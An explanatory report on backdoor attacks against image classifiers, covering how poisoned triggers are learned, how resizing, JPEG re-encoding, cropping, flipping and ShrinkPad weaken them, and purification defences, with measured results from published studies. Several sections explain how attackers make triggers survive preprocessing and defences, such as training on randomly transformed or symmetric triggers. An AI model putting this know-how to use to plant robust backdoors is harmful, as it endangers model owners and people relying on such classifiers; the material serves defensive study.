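# Why backdoor triggers in images work, and why resizing and re-encoding can break them

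## How a backdoor trigger works and what happens to an image before it is classified

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a grid of pixel values to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit sign". During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images. A backdoor attack tampers with this training so that the classifier assigns images containing a chosen visual pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker has picked, the target class. The classifier still behaves as its owner expects on images without the trigger.

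In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier for US traffic signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carried a special sticker, an example that surveys still use. Backdoors with triggers of this kind, such as a yellow Post-it note, reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary signs by less than 1%.

A network learns a backdoor trigger during training, whereas the better-known adversarial examples use a small computed disturbance to fool an honestly trained network. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) emphasises that a backdoor trigger is meant to work on any input. The attacker prepares one pattern and reuses it on every picture. The attack therefore depends on the pattern staying close to the form the network learned, even though photographs are usually altered before they reach the network.

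### Poisoned images, blending and the two measures

In this report's running example, an attacker wants a traffic-sign classifier to label a photograph "speed limit" whenever a yellow square appears in the lower left. The attacker poisons a small share of the training photographs by adding the square to each and changing its label to "speed limit". In a stealthier variety, the clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so a person who checks the labels finds no mistake.

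One formula describes how the square gets into the picture:

x' = (1 − α)x + αt

Here x is the original image, t the trigger, x' the result, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets the trigger's opacity. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel of 100 under a trigger pixel of 200 becomes 120 at α = 0.2 and 200 at α = 1. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used one α for the whole image, which produces a faint overlay. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, let α differ from pixel to pixel, so the formula also covers patches, with α set to 1 inside the yellow square and 0 everywhere else. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) does the same with a separate mask, a map of ones and zeros that marks where the blending applies. Some triggers don't fit the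 formula. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, point out that WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, neither replaces pixels nor adds a pattern to them.

Training then uses the clean and poisoned images together. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer departs from the label, and the training algorithm looks for weights that minimise the average loss over all the images, without distinguishing clean from poisoned. It lowers the loss on clean photographs by learning what signs look like, and on poisoned ones by learning to link the yellow square to their label.

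Two measures describe the outcome. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write both as probabilities over a set of test images, with f for the classifier and y for the correct label:

clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

attack success rate (ASR) = Pr[f(x') = target class]

The attacker needs both high accuracy on clean images and a high attack success rate, because an owner who tests the model would notice a drop in clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues achieved both by adding only 115 poisoned images to a face recogniser's training set of around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They blended a pattern of random noise into the added images at α = 0.2. When they blended the same pattern into test images at α = 0.5, the model assigned 97.43% of them to the target person. Its clean accuracy was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained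 without poisoned data.

ASR figures from different papers are not always comparable. Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the model's confidence exceeded 0.85, a condition that many experiments omit. Some experiments also include test images that already belong to the target class. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an ASR of about 9.8% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, when the trigger's intensity was reduced to zero. Presumably about a tenth of the test digits already had the target label, so an ASR near 10% on such a dataset can mean that the trigger has no effect.

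### Why a network learns the trigger so readily

Stop signs appear at different distances and angles, in sun and rain, and behind branches, so a network can't rely on a single patch of pixels and has to find what the signs have in common. The yellow square is a simpler clue than the sign because it is the same in every poisoned image, and in our example every image that contains it has the label "speed limit".

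In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with nine attacks in turn and tracked the loss on poisoned and clean images separately. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, it was almost zero on the poisoned images after two passes through the data. They argue that an attack more or less requires a trigger that is easy to learn, since a harder one would need many more poisoned images.

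To a network, a trigger may be no different from any other feature in the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) takes this view and argues that nobody can tell a trigger from an existing feature without prior knowledge of what natural images look like. Its detection method assumes only that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

Where a person would see a yellow square, the network may have learned something narrower, such as a square of a particular size, with particular edges, at a particular place in the frame. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of trigger characteristics, found that a backdoor's success varied with the trigger's position. This suggests that convolutional networks sometimes use absolute location, even though their design should make them largely insensitive to it. The trigger's size also affected the attack success rate (ASR) more than the share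 of poisoned images did. Preprocessing changes both position and size.

### From the attacker's file to the first layer

Suppose the attacker stamps the yellow square, 64 pixels wide, into a 1024×1024-pixel photograph. The file then has to reach the classifier.

The image is first uploaded to a website or app, which may shrink and re-encode it. Re-encoding means decoding the file and saving it again, usually as a JPEG, which discards fine detail to save space. Lin and colleagues list compression during transmission and downsampling during data collection among the ordinary causes of altered triggers. Re-encoding at the same size leaves the yellow square where it was, with slightly smudged edges. A faint pattern of pixel-sized noise loses much more because it consists of fine detail.

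Next, a software library decodes the file into pixels. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) lists the stages for a JPEG. The decoder reads the bytes, unpacks the variable-length codes, puts the numbers back in order, and rescales them. It then applies an inverse discrete cosine transform, which turns a sum of wave patterns back into a block of pixels. Decoding can change individual pixel values slightly, by an amount that depends on the decoder, but it does not move or shrink anything in the image.

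Colour conversion usually happens in the same operation. JPEG files store brightness separately from colour, while most networks take red, green and blue values, so the library has to convert between them, and rounding slightly changes the pattern's colours. Some hardware decoders go through a format called NV12, which needs only 12 bits per pixel because neighbouring pixels share their colour information. This makes the yellow bleed a little at the edges of the square. A program that mistakenly swaps the red and blue channels causes a larger change, turning yellow into cyan.

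Resizing changes the image more. A network usually accepts only one input size. *RobustART* (2021) describes scaling images to 256×256 pixels as the common recipe for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This shrinks the attacker's photograph by a factor of four, so the square goes from 64 pixels wide to 16. Its edges blur if the resizing method averages neighbouring pixels. A pattern with details one or two pixels wide may average out to almost nothing or become a completely different pattern, depending on which pixels the method uses.

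In the same recipe, the program then crops the image to its central 224×224 pixels, removing a 16-pixel border on every side. If the attacker had put the square right in the corner, it would fall entirely within that border, and the network would receive an ordinary photograph of a stop sign. If the square were 64 pixels in from both edges in the original image, it would survive whole but end up flush with the corner of the cropped image. Cropping can cut off the trigger or move it relative to the frame, but it doesn't weaken any part it keeps.

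The last step is normalisation. The program converts the pixel values from bytes to decimal numbers and rescales them to the range the model expects, typically by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. This changes the trigger and its surroundings in the same proportion, so the pattern keeps its shape. Normalisation is the least likely of these steps to disturb a backdoor, as long as it is the same in training and in use. If it differs, the model also classifies clean images less accurately, and the owner will probably notice.

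### The same step in different libraries

These steps can vary between systems and libraries. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) notes that the JPEG standard does not require decoders to produce bit-for-bit identical output. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) reports that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, has a fast and an accurate mode for decompressing JPEG files, and the system determines which one runs. The same paper also found that libraries convert colours inconsistently.

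The most detailed measurements are in *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of what happens when developers train a model with one set of tools and deploy it with another. In one experiment, ResNet-50, a standard network, was trained on ImageNet images decoded by Pillow, a common Python library. It scored 76.43% on test images that were also decoded by Pillow. The score was practically the same when OpenCV, another common library, decoded the test images, but fell to 75.31% with FFmpeg, a video tool.

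Resizing gave odder results. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on images resized with Pillow's bilinear method, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original image.

| Resizing method at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pillow, bilinear (as in training) | 76.57% |
| Pillow, bicubic | 76.51% |
| OpenCV, bilinear | 75.35% |
| OpenCV, bicubic | 74.07% |
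| Pillow, nearest neighbour | 72.17% |
| OpenCV, nearest neighbour | 72.09% |

Switching from bilinear to bicubic resizing within Pillow barely lowered accuracy, but keeping the same method and changing the library lowered it by more than a point. The term "bilinear resizing" in a developer's documentation therefore doesn't fully specify what happens to the pixels. Small networks lost more accuracy, including one designed for microcontrollers that lost up to 9.3 points when the resizing method changed. Leaving out a step can matter as much. *MLModelScope* (2020) reports that omitting the central crop changed accuracy by between 1.45% and 7.5%.

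All these numbers concern ordinary photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about triggers. The choice of decoder most likely doesn't matter for a bright square 16 pixels wide, but it could matter for a trigger made of brightness changes of one or two levels, because two decoders can differ by a similar amount. Mismatched resizing is the more serious risk for any finely detailed pattern. *SysNoise* found that the effects of resizing mismatches concentrate at the edges and corners of objects.

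*SysNoise* also tested a remedy: picking the resizing method at random for each training step. The resulting network scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six methods in the table. An attacker who controls training could prepare a backdoor for unfamiliar software the same way.

### Before training and in use

Preprocessing acts on a trigger in two separate places, and the consequences differ.

Images are first processed before training, when whoever trains the model decodes, resizes and crops the poisoned images along with all the others. If this removes the yellow square, the network is trained on some stop signs labelled "speed limit" with nothing visible to set them apart. At worst, these images act as labelling errors, and the backdoor never forms.

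Research on learning speed hints at this effect. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, confirmed that networks learn most triggers faster than they learn natural content. The exception was the small patch used in the *BadNets* attack, which took longer to learn but eventually reached a high ASR. An earlier version of *BackdoorBench* (2024) suggests that the patch may be so small that random transformations during training sometimes cut it off. In experiments by Li, Koren and colleagues, the same attack was among those learned quickly, and they had switched off such transformations because they hinder backdoors. The two results fit this explanation, but nobody has isolated the cause, since the experiments also differed in other ways.

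Image processing can also affect the attack when the model is in use. The backdoor already exists by then, but a triggered image may no longer activate it after decoding, resizing and cropping. Li, Zhai and colleagues represent such changes as a transformation T, so the model classifies T(x) instead of the image x that the attacker prepared. They propose choosing T deliberately as a defence, whereas ordinary preprocessing is chosen for other reasons, such as saving bandwidth or fitting the network's input size.

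Changing the trigger does not necessarily weaken the attack if the same change occurs in training and deployment. Suppose the training program and the deployed program both shrink the square from 64 pixels to 16. The network was trained only on the 16-pixel square, so a 16-pixel square activates the backdoor. The attack fails because of a difference between the trigger the model learned and the trigger it receives in use, called a train–test trigger mismatch. The exception is a step that erases the pattern entirely, which defeats the attack even when both programs apply it. A claim that an attack "fails under resizing" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the poisoned images, the triggered images, or both were resized.

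How much of this an attacker can plan for depends on what they control. Dunnett and colleagues distinguish two cases, in the first of which the attacker only supplies data. Chen and colleagues assumed an especially weak attacker of this kind, who slips a few dozen images into someone else's collection and knows neither the network nor the rest of the data. Attackers who only supply data don't choose the training software, so they have to guess what it will do to the pattern. A large, solid patch well away from the edges is a safer choice than a delicate texture.

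In the second case, the attacker controls training. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who sends a network design to an outside trainer and receives the finished weights. The customer accepts the model if it reaches a set accuracy on test images the trainer has never seen. Those images do not contain the trigger, so the check does not test for the backdoor. The trainer may add images, change the settings of the learning algorithm or write weights by hand, and can pass the poisoned images through whatever resizing and compression the customer is likely to use. The *BadNets* attack needs less control than its inventors assumed. Dunnett and colleagues class it as a data-supply attack, because the attacker only has to stamp and relabel images. They class WaNet as an attack that needs control of training.

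Neither attacker usually controls the last stage, the customer's software in daily use. Yet many experiments add the trigger to the pixel array just before it enters the network, after every step that could have altered the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) notes that digital attacks of this sort assume the attacker can access the image-processing pipeline at run time.

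Popular datasets make it easy to skip resizing and JPEG decoding in experiments. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and come ready for a small network, so there is no large photograph to scale down and no JPEG file to decode. Chen and colleagues likewise used face images that had already been extracted and aligned before they added the pattern. An attack success rate (ASR) close to 100% under these conditions shows that the network learned the trigger, but not whether a photograph could deliver it through a real upload. When Chen and colleagues moved from pasted-on glasses to people wearing real glasses in front of a camera, digitally edited images were no longer enough to poison the training data, and they had to add real photographs.

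## A small patch that is flipped, shifted or shrunk

Moving the trigger by a few pixels is the simplest way to create a mismatch between the training and test triggers. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) measured how far it can move before the backdoor stops working. They trained two standard networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10, with a 3×3-pixel black and grey square in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% when test images had the square in the same place, but fell below 50% when the square was two or three pixels away.

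Their ASR leaves out test images that already belong to the target class, so a trigger with no effect scores close to zero.

A shift of three pixels is less than a tenth of the image's width, but it moves a three-pixel patch completely off the pixels it covered in training. A larger trigger would still overlap its old position after the same shift, so the figure doesn't apply to every patch.

Li and colleagues then left the square in its corner and changed only the grey pixels, which had a brightness of 128 during training. The ASR fell sharply when they darkened these pixels but did not change when they lightened them. This may be because the pattern fades into a plain black square as the grey pixels darken, but stands out more as they lighten. They are cautious about this result because a trigger's appearance can change in many ways and they tested only one.

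### Flipping and shrinking as a defence

A defender doesn't know whether an image contains a trigger, or where it would be, so Li and colleagues proposed altering the whole of every incoming image before the model classifies it. One method, Flip, mirrors the image from left to right, so a patch in the bottom right corner ends up in the bottom left. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image by a few pixels, places it at random within a frame of the original size, and fills the rest with black.

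These tests used a version of the trigger with its grey pixels changed to white. On VGG-19, flipping cut the BadNets attack success rate from 100% to 1.1%, and shrinking by four pixels cut it to 1.6%. The corresponding rates for ResNet-34 were 0.8% and 1.5%. Flipping lowered VGG-19's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 91.0%, and shrinking lowered it to 87.6%. Both defences worked about as well when the patch was blended in at α = 0.2.

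Flipping failed against a clean-label attack with a symmetric trigger, because the mirror image of a symmetric pattern is the same pattern. The attack success rate on VGG-19 was 95.6% before flipping and 95.7% after. An attacker who expects a flip can therefore get around it by choosing a symmetric trigger. Shrinking by four pixels still reduced the success rate of this attack to 3.7%.

Much of ShrinkPad's effect comes from moving the patch. A 32-pixel image shrunk by four pixels is 28 pixels wide and can sit in the original frame in 25 positions, five horizontally by five vertically. A patch in the bottom right corner stays there in only one of these positions, with all the padding along the top and left. In 21 of the 25, the patch moves by at least two pixels horizontally or vertically.

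The same calculation works for smaller amounts of shrinking. The table shows the results, assuming that all positions are equally likely, next to the ASR that Li and colleagues measured for the BadNets patch.

| Pixels removed | Possible positions | Patch stays in its corner | ASR, VGG-19 | ASR, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 91.8% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 9 | 11% | 22.7% | 14.9% |
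| 3 | 16 | 6% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 25 | 4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

When the image shrinks by one pixel, the ASR is far higher than 25%, so both networks must often respond to a patch that is one pixel out of place. VGG-19 is clearly more tolerant. When the image shrinks by four pixels, the ASR is below 4%, which suggests that the patch often fails even when it stays in its corner.

Interpolation is the likely cause. Shrinking reduces the patch's width from 3 pixels to 2.625, but an image can't have fractional pixels. With plain bilinear resizing, two of the patch's three columns come entirely from the patch, and the third is about 64% patch and 36% background. A white edge pixel of brightness 255 next to a background of 100 becomes about 200. Black and white pixels inside the patch also mix, which reduces the pattern's contrast.

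Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output, fit this account. Li and colleagues found that the most influential pixels in triggered images were mainly on the patch before ShrinkPad and mainly on the photographed object afterwards.

Changes that leave the patch in place did little to reduce the ASR. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels reduced ResNet-34's clean accuracy from 94.1% to 36.4%, but the BadNets ASR stayed at 100%. Under random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, the ASR of all three attacks stayed at or above 92%. Part of this result was inevitable because changing hue or saturation doesn't affect pure black or white pixels, so a yellow square would have been a harder test for the attacker.

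Three established defences reduced the BadNets ASR on VGG-19 to between 0.6% and 2.1%, about as low as flipping and shrinking did, but they took much longer. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and then repairs the model, took around 30,000 seconds on VGG-19, whereas flipping and shrinking need no training.

### Why the order of stamping and augmentation matters

A shift of three pixels could break a backdoor, even though developers usually train image classifiers with augmentation. Augmentation randomly flips, crops or otherwise varies the training images so that the network doesn't depend on exact positions.

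Li and colleagues say the two defences reduce clean accuracy only slightly because normal images went through similar transformations during training, though they do not list flips among the training steps. The sharp drop in attack success after a shift of two or three pixels suggests that the patch was added after any such transformation, always in the same corner. The networks would then have learned to recognise a shifted deer but not a shifted patch, because they had never seen one.

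Stamping the patch first would produce a different backdoor. A common CIFAR-10 recipe adds four pixels of padding to every side of an image and cuts out a random 32×32 window. There are 81 possible windows. If the patch is already in the bottom right corner, 25 windows keep it whole, 24 cut off part of it and 32 remove it entirely. The 25 that keep it whole move it up and left by zero to four pixels, the same shifts that ShrinkPad produces when it removes four pixels. The training images would therefore show the patch in all those positions, although never in its shrunken form. With random flips, they would also show it in the bottom left corner.

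An attacker who only supplies data has to stamp the trigger on the images before augmentation, which happens later on the victim's computer. About 40% of the poisoned images would then lose the trigger on any given pass through the data, which should make the backdoor slower to learn but less dependent on position. An attacker who controls training can choose either order. If Li and colleagues stamped the trigger after augmentation, the same patch would probably be less fragile in a poisoned dataset that the victim augments than the steep losses they measured suggest.

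### Training the backdoor on moving triggers

If a fixed trigger fails because the network was trained on only one form of it, an attacker can vary that form during training. Li and colleagues also tested this approach, randomly flipping each poisoned training image and then applying a random ShrinkPad of up to four pixels before feeding it to the network.

The enhanced attack adds a second average to the ordinary training objective, this time over transformations:

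min over w of E_θ [ average of L(f_w(x), y) over D_clean and D_poisoned(θ) ]

Here w stands for the weights, f_w for the classifier with those weights, and L for the loss. θ stands for the settings of the transformation, such as whether to flip the image and how far to shrink it. E_θ means the average over those settings. D_poisoned(θ) is the set of poisoned images after a transformation with settings θ, all labelled with the target class. Computing this average exactly would require every possible version of every poisoned image. The attacker instead draws one random θ for each poisoned image on each training pass, so over many passes the network trains on a wide range of versions.

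ShrinkPad leaves black borders, and if only the poisoned images had them, the network might learn the borders as the trigger. The attack would then appear to survive ShrinkPad when the defence had actually added a new trigger. To rule this out, Li and colleagues applied the same random transformations to the clean training images when they tested the enhanced attacks against the defences.

The table shows the ASR with fixed and with randomly transformed triggers. Each cell gives the figure for VGG-19 first, then ResNet-34.

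| Attack and training | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, fixed | 100% / 100% | 1.1% / 0.8% | 1.6% / 1.5% |
| BadNets, transformed | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Blended patch, fixed | 100% / 100% | 0.9% / 0.8% | 1.8% / 1.8% |
| Blended patch, transformed | 99.9% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% | 98.7% / 99.5% |
| Clean-label, fixed | 95.6% / 98.7% | 95.7% / 98.8% | 3.7% / 4.8% |
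| Clean-label, transformed | 86.0% / 96.4% | 86.3% / 97.3% | 90.9% / 98.7% |

Nearly all the enhanced attacks reached an ASR between 90% and 100% under both defences. The exception was the clean-label attack on VGG-19, which reached 86.3% under flipping and was also weaker than its fixed version with no defence. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of poisoned images. A varying trigger is harder to learn and so needs more examples, and the clean-label attack had fewer than the others because it poisoned only a quarter of the images in a single class.

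Attackers usually don't know what preprocessing the deployed system uses, so the method depends on guessing, as Li and colleagues explain in the 2021 version of their paper. The attacker chooses a set of widely used transformations and a maximum strength for each. The attacker doesn't need to know the defender's exact settings, but the method assumes that the defender's steps fall within the chosen range.

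In the experiments, when the attacker trained with up to four pixels of shrinking, the ASR stayed high as long as the defender removed four or fewer pixels, and dropped dramatically beyond that. When the defender always removed four pixels, the ASR rose from zero to almost 100% as the maximum shrinking used in training approached four. The defender can therefore lower the ASR again by shrinking images more, though this further reduces clean accuracy, and the attacker can respond by training with a wider range of shrinking.

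An attacker needs control of training to vary the poisoned images on every pass. An attacker who only supplies data could still give each image its own random version of the trigger. This should produce a weaker form of the same effect, since the network would train on only one version of each image.

Li and colleagues also printed some CIFAR-10 images with the trigger and photographed them from near and far. The network with the enhanced BadNets backdoor classified all the photographs shown as the target class, "deer", while the network with the ordinary backdoor classified none of them as deer. The researchers then photographed scenes unlike anything in CIFAR-10, and the enhanced attack worked equally well on those. These are a handful of pictures with no measured success rate, so they show only that the method can work through a camera.

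More recent measurements confirm the main result on CIFAR-10 but not on every dataset. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, tested PhysicalBA, a version of the transformation-trained attack. On CIFAR-10, with a 2×2-pixel patch, it kept an ASR of 91.14% under ShrinkPad. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs on which the patch measured 9×9 pixels, ShrinkPad raised the ASR from 69.09% to 85.26%. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the ASR fell from 100% to 3.04%. Clean accuracy also fell there, from 97.88% to 43.87%, so shrinking the signs made them harder for the network to recognize, with or without a trigger.

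### Purifying images before classification

Flipping and shrinking rely on damaging the trigger more than the rest of the picture. *Mask and Restore* (2023) notes that stronger blurring or ShrinkPad disables more triggers but also lowers accuracy on clean images. Purification methods add a repair step to avoid this tradeoff, which lets them damage the image more heavily first.

ZIP (zero-shot image purification, 2023) blurs the image and removes its colour, then restores the lost detail with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images back into clean ones. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) explains that SampDetox (2024) treats faint and visible triggers separately. SampDetox adds light noise to the whole image to suppress faint triggers. It then uses a measure of structural similarity to locate visible ones, adds much stronger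 noise there, and removes the noise with a diffusion model.

Neither method works by moving the trigger, so training on flipped and shrunken patches does not directly prepare the attacker for them. The first two columns of results below come from Yu and colleagues. The last comes from *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026), which used a larger patch. All results are for CIFAR-10, and each cell gives the ASR followed by clean accuracy.

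| Defence | Fixed 2×2 patch | Transformation-trained 2×2 patch | Fixed 6×6 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 88.41% | 100% / 94.59% | 100% / 95.0% |
| ShrinkPad | 2.85% / 57.99% | 91.14% / 91.45% | 49.5% / 69.9% |
| ZIP | 0.90% / 82.55% | 0.80% / 87.00% | 100% / 88.6% |
| SampDetox | 1.04% / 77.54% | 1.06% / 81.48% | 98.8% / 76.3% |

Both purifiers cut the success rate of the transformation-trained attack with the 2×2 patch to about 1%, where ShrinkPad had failed. They had almost no effect on the 6×6 patch. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion models may reconstruct a trigger of that size with the rest of the image. Blurring probably contributes to the difference, since it mixes a two-pixel-wide patch into its surroundings but can leave the middle of a six-pixel-wide patch recognisable. The two tests also used different networks, ResNet-34 and ResNet-18, so the comparison does not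 isolate the effect of patch size.

*BadToken* (2025) tested ZIP on a backdoored model that writes captions for images. The purified images still largely kept the features that activate the backdoor, particularly when the trigger was a patch. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to applying the same damage to the whole image, whatever the trigger looks like.

The table also shows that ShrinkPad lowers clean accuracy much more on some networks than on others. Accuracy fell by about 30 points for the network with the fixed 2×2 patch, but by only three for the one trained on transformed triggers. Li and colleagues had measured a loss of about four points on VGG-19. Most likely, some of these networks were trained on shifted or shrunken images and others were not. A defender who plans to shrink incoming images should therefore train on shrunken ones, but that also helps the attacker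 if the poisoned images go through the same augmentation.

Methods that search for the trigger have a different weakness. BDMAE, proposed in *Mask and Restore*, looks for a suspicious region, covers it and fills the hole with a network trained to complete partly hidden images. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it reduced the ASR of the fixed 2×2 patch to 0.66% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. When the trigger was a faint cartoon spread across the whole picture, the ASR remained at 97% because there was no single region to cover.

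Miah and Bi compared ten ways of distorting an image and then reversing the distortion, using 100 CIFAR-10 images and five attacks. Shrinking the image to half size and enlarging it again reduced the ASR most on average. Their own defence shrinks the image and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail learned from other photographs. Unlike ShrinkPad, this returns the patch to its original position, so the defence has to work by changing the patch's appearance. If this stage appears to have failed, a second stage filters out one band of spatial frequencies at a time. The defence reduced the ASR of the 6×6 patch to 2.4%, with a clean accuracy of 86.5%. It took an average of 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.70 seconds for ZIP and 6.17 seconds for SampDetox.

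On traffic signs, the same defence reduced the BadNets ASR from 93.7% to 54.4%. ZIP reduced it to 50.6% and SampDetox to 24.2%. ShrinkPad reduced it to 16.2%, but clean accuracy was 9.1%, which made the classifier useless. Yu and colleagues used a smaller patch and reported a much lower ASR of 4.06% for SampDetox, but clean accuracy fell from 98.31% to 54.83%. Miah and Bi measured a clean accuracy of 89.2% with SampDetox. They note that its diffusion model had been trained on the same dataset they used for testing, an advantage that a defender won't always have.

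Both 2026 comparisons come from researchers presenting their own defence, and neither includes an attacker who trained against the purifiers. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Its trigger, designed to survive compression, kept an ASR of 98.72% after blurring and 100% after added noise, although the paper did not test it against a diffusion model's repair step. In principle, an attacker could replace the flips and shrinking in the training objective with a purifier. The main obstacle would be computing time. Miah and Bi measured about five seconds per image for SampDetox on their BadNets test, so purifying 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images once would take roughly three and a half hours.

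## A square trigger on a face recogniser

ShrinkPad changes a trigger's position, size and fine detail at once, so it is hard to tell which change weakens the trigger. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) separated these effects by applying 18 distortions to the trigger of a backdoored face recogniser. They applied each distortion separately, at increasing strength, and recorded the ASR at each step.

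The recogniser is a version of VGG-Face, a network that assigns a photograph to one of 2,622 people. Other researchers had already planted the backdoor and published the model. They computed a pattern that produced a strong response in the existing network, then retrained the network on extra images containing that pattern, which did not require the full training data. The trigger is a coloured square that covers about 7% of the image. *CLEANN* (2020), which tested a defence on the same kind of model, gives the input size as 224×224 pixels, so the square is roughly 60 pixels wide.

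Pasquini and Böhme blended the square into each photograph at α = 0.7, so the photograph beneath it shows through at 30% strength. They then saved the result as a JPEG at quality 75, decoded it and passed it to the network.

The main test set had 2,622 photographs, one of each person the model was trained to recognise. With the trigger in its original form, the model assigned 89% of them to the target person and still recognised 10% correctly. Without the trigger, its accuracy was 75%, three points below that of the original model. On 1,000 photographs of strangers, the ASR was close to 100% and fell more slowly under distortion, possibly because the model had no correct identity to assign them instead.

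### The ASR without a trigger

Pasquini and Böhme sorted the photographs by where the square would land and found that this model's attack success rate (ASR) stays above zero without the trigger. The table shows results for the same photographs with no trigger.

| Where the square would land | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Assigned to target, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
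| Clear of the face | 54% | 48% | 32% |
| On the edge of the face | 98% | 95% | 3% |
| On the edge and the mouth | 97% | 91% | 6% |

The square misses the face mostly when the face is small, and the original model seems to have trouble with small faces. Retraining apparently made the model name the target person in many of its mistakes.

These figures give an overall accuracy of 75% only if about four in ten photographs belong in the top row. The model would then assign roughly one in six photographs to the target with no trigger present. The 50% ASR that Pasquini and Böhme treat as critical is therefore about halfway between no effect and the trigger's full effect.

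*ConFoc* (2020) tested another defence on the same model and avoided the problem by using only 40 people whom the model rarely misclassified. It also reports many mislabelled photographs in the VGG-Face dataset, which may explain part of the low accuracy.

### Moving, turning and resizing the square

The curves differ in shape as well as steepness.

| Distortion of the trigger | Effect on the ASR |
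|---|---|
| Rotating or slanting | Steady fall, similar in both directions |
| Resizing | Much faster fall when shrinking than when enlarging |
| Shifting | Peaks at multiples of eight pixels; a rise towards the image centre |
| Removing part of the square | Fastest fall when the inner or upper-left part is missing |
| Changing brightness | Similar fall for darker and lighter triggers |
| Increasing contrast or opacity | Rise |
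| Changing sharpness | Almost none |

Misplacing the trigger and covering parts of it limited the attack most. Pasquini and Böhme found no invisible distortion that brought the ASR below 50%. The backdoor is therefore much less delicate than the one on CIFAR-10, which a shift of two or three pixels broke. The trigger's larger size probably explains much of the difference, since three pixels is only about 5% of this square's width.

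Pasquini and Böhme don't explain why shrinking does more harm than enlarging, but the geometry suggests a reason. They kept the centre of the square fixed as they resized it. At half its width, the square covers only a quarter of its original area, and the photograph reappears in the rest. An enlarged square still covers all of that area, though with a magnified version of its middle. Shrinking also discards detail that enlarging keeps. Preprocessing usually shrinks photographs, which is worse than enlarging them for an attacker who sized the trigger for the network's input.

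In the removal tests, some parts of the square mattered more than others. Removing the outer or bottom-right part had the same effect as removing an equal number of pixels at random, whereas removing the inner or upper-left part reduced the ASR much more. The inner part may contain the features that the network relies on most. Pasquini and Böhme suggest that the photograph underneath may also matter for the upper-left part. If that part covers some of the face, removing it both weakens the trigger and reveals features that help identify the person.

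The same reasoning could explain why the ASR rose when the square moved towards the centre of the image, where it would hide more of the face. This is compatible with the attack working best on photographs in which the square did not touch the face at all, because that result compares different photographs rather than trigger positions within the same one. The photographs in which the square missed the face are mostly those with small faces, which the model often assigns to the target anyway.

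A second model, which sorts faces into age ranges, provides a partial check. Its backdoor was planted by the same method and makes it choose the range 0–2 years. On this model, moving the square towards the centre brought no advantage, and removing one part of it did about as much harm as removing another. Neither peculiarity of the face recogniser appeared, as might happen if both depended on how the square overlaps the face. However, the two models also differ in architecture and trigger pattern. The age model's ASR started below 85% and never dropped below 40%, even with the whole trigger removed, which left less room for differences to appear.

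The 40% floor has the same cause as the floor on the face recogniser. The original age model was right only about 55% of the time, and after poisoning almost all its mistakes went to the target class. A defence tested on such a model could remove every trace of the trigger and still leave a measured ASR of 40%.

### Colour, contrast and sharpness

Making the trigger more opaque than it was in training increased the ASR. The network had learned the pattern with 30% of a photograph mixed into it, so a purer copy probably activates the backdoor more strongly. Higher contrast could work similarly, by making the light parts lighter and the dark parts darker. A test trigger that differs from the training trigger can therefore help the attacker if the difference strengthens the features the network learned.

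Both brightening and darkening reduced the attack success rate, probably because pixel values have a fixed range. When the whole pattern becomes very light or very dark, many of its pixels reach the same limit and the differences between them disappear.

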